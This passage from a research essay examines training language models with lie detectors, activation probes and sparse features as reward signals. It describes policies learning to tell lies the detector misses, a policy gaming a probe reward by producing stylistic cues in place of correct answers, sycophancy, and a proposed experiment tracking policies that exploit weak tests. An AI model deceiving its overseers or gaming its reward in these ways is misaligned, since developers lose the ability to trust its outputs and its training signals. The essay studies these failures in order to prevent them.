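The one-third threshold assumes that the policy's lies are as easy to detect as those in the dataset. But a policy trained with GRPO can learn to tell the lies that the detector misses. Suppose that six of its eight answers to a prompt are truthful, one is a lie the detector would catch, and one is a lie it would miss. If the reward model scores them correctly, the average is 0.875. Each truthful answer is 0.125 above the average and the undetected lie is 1.125 above it, so the lie gets more weight than all six truthful answers together. Repeating this over many prompts makes undetected lies more common and detected ones rarer. The detection rate on the policy's own answers then falls well below the rate the researchers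 measured on the dataset, and lying earns more reward on average than telling the truth.

The reward model has no access to the detector, but the labellers treat detected and undetected lies differently, so their labels contain information about which lies the detector misses. How well a reward model can learn this depends on the number of examples. The labelled set has 58,500 pairs, so a detector that catches 70% of lies leaves about 17,600 undetected, while one that catches 91% leaves about 5,300.

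The researchers measured this by training a second reward model on the actual rewards instead of the labellers' choices. It identified about 70% of the undetected lies when the detection rate was around 60%, about 35% when it was 88%, and almost none near 100%. Training with this more capable reward model also produced deceptive policies at higher detection rates than training with the ordinary one.

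An accurate detector may therefore keep the policy honest partly because the reward model can't distinguish lies the detector would miss from lies it would catch. Any lie the detector misses still gets a higher reward than the truth. A reward model that needed fewer examples to learn this distinction could do so at detection rates that now seem safe.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. As the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the second reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%, but the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also affected deception. At a detection rate of around 70%, strengthening the penalty reduced deception towards zero, while cutting it to less than half its usual strength produced undetected lies about 90% of the time. At a detection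 rate of 90%, the penalty made much less difference.

DPO has less opportunity to find lies that the detector misses because it learns from only one truthful answer and one lie per prompt. But its low deception rate also partly reflects how little it changed the model, since the original Llama was already honest 78% of the time. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, agreed with human labels only 91% of the time, so the difference between DPO's 15% deception rate and the original model's 22% is hard to interpret. If a developer repeatedly labelled the policy's new answers with the same detector and trained on those too, DPO would probably become less effective at preventing such lies.

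A serious limitation of the whole proposal is that a filter's error rate on existing labels measures how clean those labels are, not what a policy will do after learning from the mistakes that remain. The filter here affects only the labels, so the policy gets less direct information about it than if the probe's score were the reward.

Checking the trained policy with the same detector still has some value. Most of the deceptive policy's answers scored below the threshold used during labelling, but many scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught these, but it would also have produced more false alarms.

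### How many careful reviews it takes

The 5% of examples with correct labels is only part of the cost, because a careful labeller also reviews every answer the detector flags. Let $f$ be the share of answers that are lies, $N$ the number of answers to label, and $k$ the number of lies needed to train the detector. With a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $u$, the number of careful reviews is

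$$\frac{k}{f}+N\big(tf+u(1-f)\big)$$

Half of DolusChat's answers are lies. Suppose a detector trained on 3,000 lies catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. Using it on 120,000 answers would require 54,600 careful reviews. The same number of reviews spread at random would catch about 46% of the lies, enough to make the average reward for lying lower than for honesty. The detector catches more lies, but it isn't needed to achieve this on this dataset.

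Its advantage is clearer when lies are rare. Suppose 10% of the answers are lies, and the developer trains a cheaper detector on 300 of them. That detector catches 80% of lies with a false positive rate of 5%, and the developer needs 18,000 reviews in total. The same number of reviews spread at random would catch 15% of lies, and the average lie would earn 1.55, more than the truth. (The paper gives 1.475, but its formula gives 1.55.) If the developer used the detector to select answers for review, the average lie would earn −0.4. These averages have the weakness already described, since they assume that the policy doesn't learn which lies succeed.

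Cundy and Gleave also tried skipping the review and treating every flag as correct, which would save 48,600 reviews in the first example. In a preliminary experiment, this worked about as well as reviewing the flags when the detection rate was 80% to 90%, but deception increased again above 90%. A detector set to catch nearly every lie also flags many truthful answers. If no reviewer corrects those flags, the labels penalise honesty and give the reward model more information about the detector. Dropping the flagged labels, as in the company's example, would at least avoid penalising truthful answers.

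### Looking for patterns in the whole dataset

The company's most damaging errors were a small group of labels that were wrong for the same reason. An auditor can search the dataset for what raters tend to reward and decide whether it should be rewarded, instead of judging each label separately.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) automated much of this search. They used a text-embedding model to convert both answers in each pair into lists of numbers, then subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder to express these differences using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature affected raters' choices between answers of the same length.

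The features predicted preferences with an average AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data. That is about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance, and people can read the features. When raters had explained a choice in their own words, the explanation matched at least one active feature 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

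Some of these preferences also appeared in the studies of hurried raters. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, a definite, unqualified answer raised it by 8 points. On LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, and users often chose toxic answers instead. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, safety on a standard test of reward models improved by 37% with no loss of general performance.

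The audit identifies preferences, but a person must decide which are mistakes. Disliking hedging, for example, is a mistake when the evidence is weak but reasonable when the hedging is pointless. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. Their method could show that raters favour precise citations, but not which citations are real.

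Features drawn from a language model's activations might contain more of that information. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model from such features and sorts them by whether they align or conflict with human preferences. An auditor could check that list for features that shouldn't be rewarded. *SparseRM* (2025) also builds a preference model from sparse features. For TruthfulQA, four of its ten most prominent features had descriptions related to judging whether statements are correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

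These descriptions are weak evidence that the features track truth. Another of the ten features responds to "negation or disagreement", so the model may partly reward answers that sound like corrections.

Readable features can also make worse detectors than raw activations. Cundy and Gleave built a second lie detector from 1,598 sparse features whose descriptions contained words related to deception. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.993 for the probe on raw activations, and it also did worse with only 300 training examples. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) found that sparse features were better than raw activations at a different task, identifying inputs altered to disturb a reward model's preferences. Cundy and Gleave may have discarded useful features by choosing them by keyword, so these results don't show which kind of detector is better for finding wrong labels.

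For the company, an audit and careful labels would work well together. If the audit showed that raters favour precise citations, the company could recheck all 2,500 pairs that contain an invented trial, along with any others in which only one answer cites a study. Rechecking the 2,500 would take 1,250 hours, a fifth of the time needed for the detector's 12,500 flags, and could correct the whole group of errors rather than an unknown share. This approach would help less with the shaving myth, because answers that repeat different myths may have no visible feature in common, and a reviewer who believes the myth will approve the label again.

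## Training a model on rewards read from representations

Even after a dataset is corrected, its labels still determine the reward. Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead trained a policy on scores from probes, a method they call reinforcement learning from feature rewards. A feature is a concept that a model's activations represent.

The aim was to make a model state fewer false facts. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, wrote long answers about subjects such as medicine, law and history. A typical answer contained about 64 checkable claims, of which 17 or 18 were false. Training repeated five steps:

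1. The policy writes an answer.
2. One probe finds the factual claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. The system flags claims that score at least 0.7.
3. A separate prompt asks the policy to maintain, retract or correct a flagged claim, and the policy writes 32 attempts.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes each attempt. A probe on the frozen copy's activations estimates whether a correction is a good one, and a fourth probe does the same for retractions.
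5. Reinforcement learning makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

The probe's score is only part of the reward. The original Gemma also gives a written judgment of whether each attempt is readable and specific, and an attempt that fails gets no reward or a small penalty. Maintaining a flagged claim also gets no reward. A correction can get up to 0.95 and a retraction about 0.65, because retracting is easier to learn. A further adjustment pushes the policy towards three corrections for every two retractions. After 60 training steps, the policy was correctly retracting about half of the false claims that the probes caught and fixing less than 3% of them. By the end of training, it was fixing about 17%.

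### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues' main result is a 58% fall in false claims, which they divide into three parts. The counts below are averages over three runs.

| | False claims per answer | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy by itself | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With retractions and corrections placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 points |
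| After subtracting the false claims they resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

The largest part of the reduction in false claims came from inserting each retraction or correction straight after the claim and letting the policy continue from there. The rest of the answer then contained fewer false claims, perhaps because the model became more cautious after reading its own corrections. The model also made about 7% fewer claims in total, but that drop is far too small to explain the reduction. In the last row, the policy resolved 3.1 false claims per answer but spoiled 0.9 true ones that the probes had wrongly flagged.

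Without the probes, the trained model would make only 10% fewer false claims. Much of the remaining reduction doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, since the original Gemma, with the same probes and inserted corrections, already made 31% fewer. Training raised the reduction to 57%, and choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction added about one percentage point.

Inserted corrections also derailed about 3% of answers. In one, the user asked about a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*. The policy generated a discussion of the case, then a statement that it had never heard of the case, and then alternated between further discussion and retractions.

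### Probes against written verdicts

To compare the probes with Gemma's written judgment, the researchers had the untrained model write 256 attempts to deal with each flagged claim. They then chose one attempt using either the probes or Gemma's written scores from 1 to 10. The paper reports an advantage of nearly 15 percentage points for the probes, but its detailed results show about 13. Attempts chosen with the probes resolved 34% of the false claims caught, compared with 22% for those chosen with the written scores and 17% for a single attempt.

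Gemma's activations evidently contained information that its written scores lacked. But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded attempts, while the written judge had no training for the task. The comparison also left out the logit margin, which might have narrowed the gap.

Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the data used to train the correction and retraction probes. In a single run, with corrections inserted, this reduced false claims by 39%. That is well short of the 58% achieved with reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning imitates examples, so the gap between the two methods can't show how much the activations contributed. A conventional reward model fitted to the same grades would have been a better comparison. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written scores hallucinated more. The researchers didn't repeat that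 experiment with the final method because of the cost.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses full training runs to compare a reward from a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reward from an 8-billion-parameter model's written verdicts. Its rubric lists criteria that a good answer to a science question should meet. Training on the probe's reward raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training on the written verdicts instead raised it to 0.594, and the verdicts took 10.7 times as long to compute.

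On a fixed set of answers, the smaller model's probe had a macro-F1 of 0.835, against 0.449 for its yes-or-no margin. This gap may overstate the model's hidden knowledge, because the researchers tuned the probe's threshold but left the margin's at zero. The same problem explained much of the gap in Villuri and colleagues' smallest model. The probe had also trained on labels from GPT-4o, whose judgments counted as correct in this test.

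The cost saving is more convincing. Grading every attempt in the first 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have taken about 9.8 million requests with web search, which Prasad and colleagues price at $344,064. The probes used $3,818 of computing time, about a ninetieth as much.

That sum excludes the cost of the labels. At the same price per request, grading the roughly 659,000 attempts used to train the two reward probes would cost about $23,000. Checking each of the five million claims used for the other two probes twice, in batches of ten, would add about $35,000. The total would still be less than a fifth of the cost of using Gemini throughout, and later training runs could reuse the labels.

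### How a grader's mistake would reach the policy

Gemini supplied the labels for all four probes and also counted the false claims in the trained policy's answers. The experiment used no human raters. Prasad and colleagues therefore showed that probes can imitate a capable automated grader with little compute, but not that probes can correct a bad one.

Suppose most of the pages that Gemini found repeated the myth that shaved hair grows back thicker. An answer correctly states that hair grows back at its original thickness, and Gemini labels this claim false. If the classification probe learns this mistake, it flags similar claims. The policy won't maintain them, because it gets no reward for maintaining a flagged claim. The correction probe has learned from the same faulty grades, so it gives a high score to "Shaved hair grows back thicker". The policy learns to replace the true claim with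 the myth, and Gemini counts one fewer false claim.

If the policy replaced two true claims of this kind in an answer with myths, the measured number of false claims would fall by two, but the actual number would rise by two.

The results suggest that the trained policy would rarely correct such an error once a probe had flagged the claim. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma kept it more than a third of the time, but the trained policy almost never did, because its reward had trained it to accept the flag.

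Gemini checked every claim twice, and the researchers treated a claim as undecided if the verdicts differed. They also checked over 500 examples by hand with their own web searches. Both precautions are better at catching occasional mistakes than errors that Gemini repeats or shares with the researchers.

A probe can remove some of the grader's errors, including a few systematic ones. For example, suppose the grader's search engine often returns outdated pages for one group of websites. Gemma's activations contain no information about the search results, so unless the affected claims have something else in common, the probe can't represent the error and, by Li and Cai's formula, won't reproduce it. But Gemma's activations probably represent how confident a claim sounds, and may well represent whether people commonly believe it, so a grader's bias towards confident-sounding or commonly believed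 claims could pass into the probe.

A simpler probe would help with some of these errors. If 1% of the labels are mistakes that follow a complicated pattern, a simple probe trained on few examples may ignore them. But if 1% of the labels correctly reject popular myths and popular belief predicts the other 99%, the probe may ignore those correct labels too. Prasad and colleagues' probes weren't especially simple. The one that classified claims used 16 attention heads to combine activations from two layers, and it was trained on millions of labels.

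### Which reward errors the policy learns

A wrong reward affects the policy only if training gives it enough weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers. Each answer has a score that determines its probability. In their simplest case, training changes the score of answer $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-\bar r\big]$$

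where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the answer, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a popular myth gets an undeserved reward of 0.9 when the average is 0.5. If the policy states the myth 30% of the time, its score rises at a rate of 0.12. A bizarre falsehood with the same reward, which the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts, rises at a rate of only 0.0004.

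Training is therefore more likely to reinforce errors that many people share, for two reasons. The model's activations are likely to represent a popular belief, which lets the probe reward it. A model trained on human text is also likely to state the belief often enough for the reward to take effect.

Some errors do no harm, such as when a false answer gets the wrong score but still scores below average. An error can even help by lowering the reward for a mediocre answer that the policy would otherwise settle on. These results assume a single prompt and exact gradients. The protection against rare falsehoods also weakens as training continues.

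### A probe that was right until training began

A probe can be unsafe to use as a reward even when it was trained on perfect labels. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, used an arithmetic game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, and a program can check every answer exactly. A linear probe on a half-billion-parameter model separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.98.

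Selecting the finished answer that the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Training the policy with the same probe as its only reward lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points. The policy had learned to produce stylistic features that correlated with correct answers in the probe's training data.

The reward was stable when the researchers multiplied the probe's score by the checking program's result, so that a wrong answer earned little or nothing. This method doesn't help a developer who wants a probe for answers that nobody can check.

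Prasad and colleagues got a much better result, perhaps because their probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, while Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe read the policy's own activations. Prasad's team also used written checks on each attempt, which may have helped. They found no sign that their policy had learned to fool the probes, but acknowledge that more training might change this. Since Gemini graded both the training data and the results, their evaluation would have missed any trick that fooled both Gemini and the probes.

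Other researchers have trained models on such rewards despite the risk. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses internal attention signals as a training reward for systems that retrieve documents before answering. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* has a safeguard somewhat like Yeung and Ramaswamy's, because its main reward uses the probe only to rank practice problems that have passed a separate validity check.

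### Subtracting a bias that is already known

A developer can also keep the reward model and use a probe to subtract one of its biases. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They trained a linear probe on a reward model's activations with about 400 labelled examples. Their new reward is

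$$\hat R = R-\lambda S$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $S$ is the probe's score for sycophancy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3. A flattering comment with a reward of 2.0 and a sycophancy score of 2 ends up with 1.4. A frank comment with a reward of 1.6 and a sycophancy score of −1 ends up with 1.9 and wins.

In the factual examples, Papadatos and Freedman labelled agreement as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. Without this distinction between sycophancy and ordinary agreement, the probe would have penalised a model for agreeing that the earth is round.

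They tested the penalty without training a policy. For each of 300 poems, they told a language model that the user liked or disliked the poem, had it write up to 32 comments, and selected the comment with the highest reward. With UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, choosing from more comments made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely. With the penalty, the feedback followed it less closely. A second reward model, trained only on synthetic preferences, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, though the penalty reduced it further. The experiment measured how positive the comments were, so it's unclear whether they became better criticism.

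The company with the hurried raters could penalize invented citations in the same way, once it had noticed the bias and collected checked examples of it. A sycophancy penalty might also discourage a model from endorsing the shaving myth to please a user, but it wouldn't help if the model would have repeated the myth anyway.

Training would be simpler still if the model already contained a reward that nobody had to fit. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) found that less than 1% of the numbers in a model's hidden state predict about as well as all of them whether its answer will be correct. Setting the most important 1% to zero in a single layer cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%. Doing the same to randomly chosen numbers had almost no effect.

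But the name "reward subsystem" overstates what the researchers found. They identified these numbers with a probe trained on whether the model's answers were correct. A probe trained on raters' verdicts might have found numbers that predict approval instead. Removing the numbers also had little effect on the model's recall of facts, so they probably don't determine whether it treats a myth as true. Xu and colleagues used them to estimate confidence and guide a search for answers, but didn't train a policy on them.

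### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains the same policy with both a conventional reward model and a probe, each fitted once to correct labels and once to labels from misled raters. Without all four versions, a probe's success could be due to better labels.

Programming would be a good first task because Wen, Zhong and colleagues have already found that raters' verdicts resemble those of a simple rule, which marks a program as correct if it passes the two easiest tests. An experimenter could apply this rule to create thousands of labels with systematic errors. A full set of tests would supply the ground truth, and comparing the rule's labels with real raters' verdicts on a sample would show whether the rule makes the same mistakes as people.

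If a careful check takes ten times as long as a quick one, 5,000 misled labels take as long to collect as 500 clean ones. The table shows invented results for the four arms. Each result is the share of the trained policy's programs that pass every test.

| | Conventional reward model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 misled labels | 40% | 42% |
| 500 clean labels | 52% | 57% |

Comparing only the usual human-label method with a probe fitted to clean labels would show a gain of 17 points. Clean labels would account for 12 of those, since the conventional reward model improved by that much without a probe, and reading activations would account for the other 5. The top row would show whether activations can correct misled labels without any clean ones. The difference there seems likely to be small, because Mallen and colleagues' probes gained nothing of this kind from Bob's labels.

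All arms should start from the same policy, train for the same number of steps and use the same penalty for moving away from that policy. Each arm needs several runs. The reward models and probes should use copies of the same pretrained model, with the probes' copies frozen. A fifth arm, rewarded with the ground truth, would show how much the policy can improve. A sixth could use the logit margin as its reward.

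Training one arm on random rewards would also be worthwhile. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this to measure how much a model improves when its reward contains no information about correctness. If random rewards raised the share of correct programs from 35% to 39%, the first arm's 40% would be much less impressive.

The clean labels must include programs that pass the two easy tests but fail the full set. Otherwise, a probe for correctness and a probe for passing the easy tests would fit the labels equally well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes the same kind of ambiguity in probes for deception.

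During training, the experimenter should regularly run the full tests on the policy's new programs and count those that pass only the easy tests. If the reward and this count both rise, the policy is exploiting the same weakness as it would if raters supplied the reward. The experimenter should also measure the probe's AUROC on the new programs. Yeung and Ramaswamy's probe was excellent on answers from the original policy, but a probe may do worse as training changes the policy.

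Approving programs that pass two easy tests and fail the rest is an error specific to a pool of raters, so a second task is needed to study errors that most people share. The policy could answer questions about common misconceptions, with misled labels taken from survey answers and clean labels based on checked evidence. Independent experts should grade its answers on subjects that appear in neither set of labels. If the probe trained with clean labels helped on new programs but not on new misconceptions, a developer could use it to correct hurried raters but would still need people who know the facts to correct the misconceptions.
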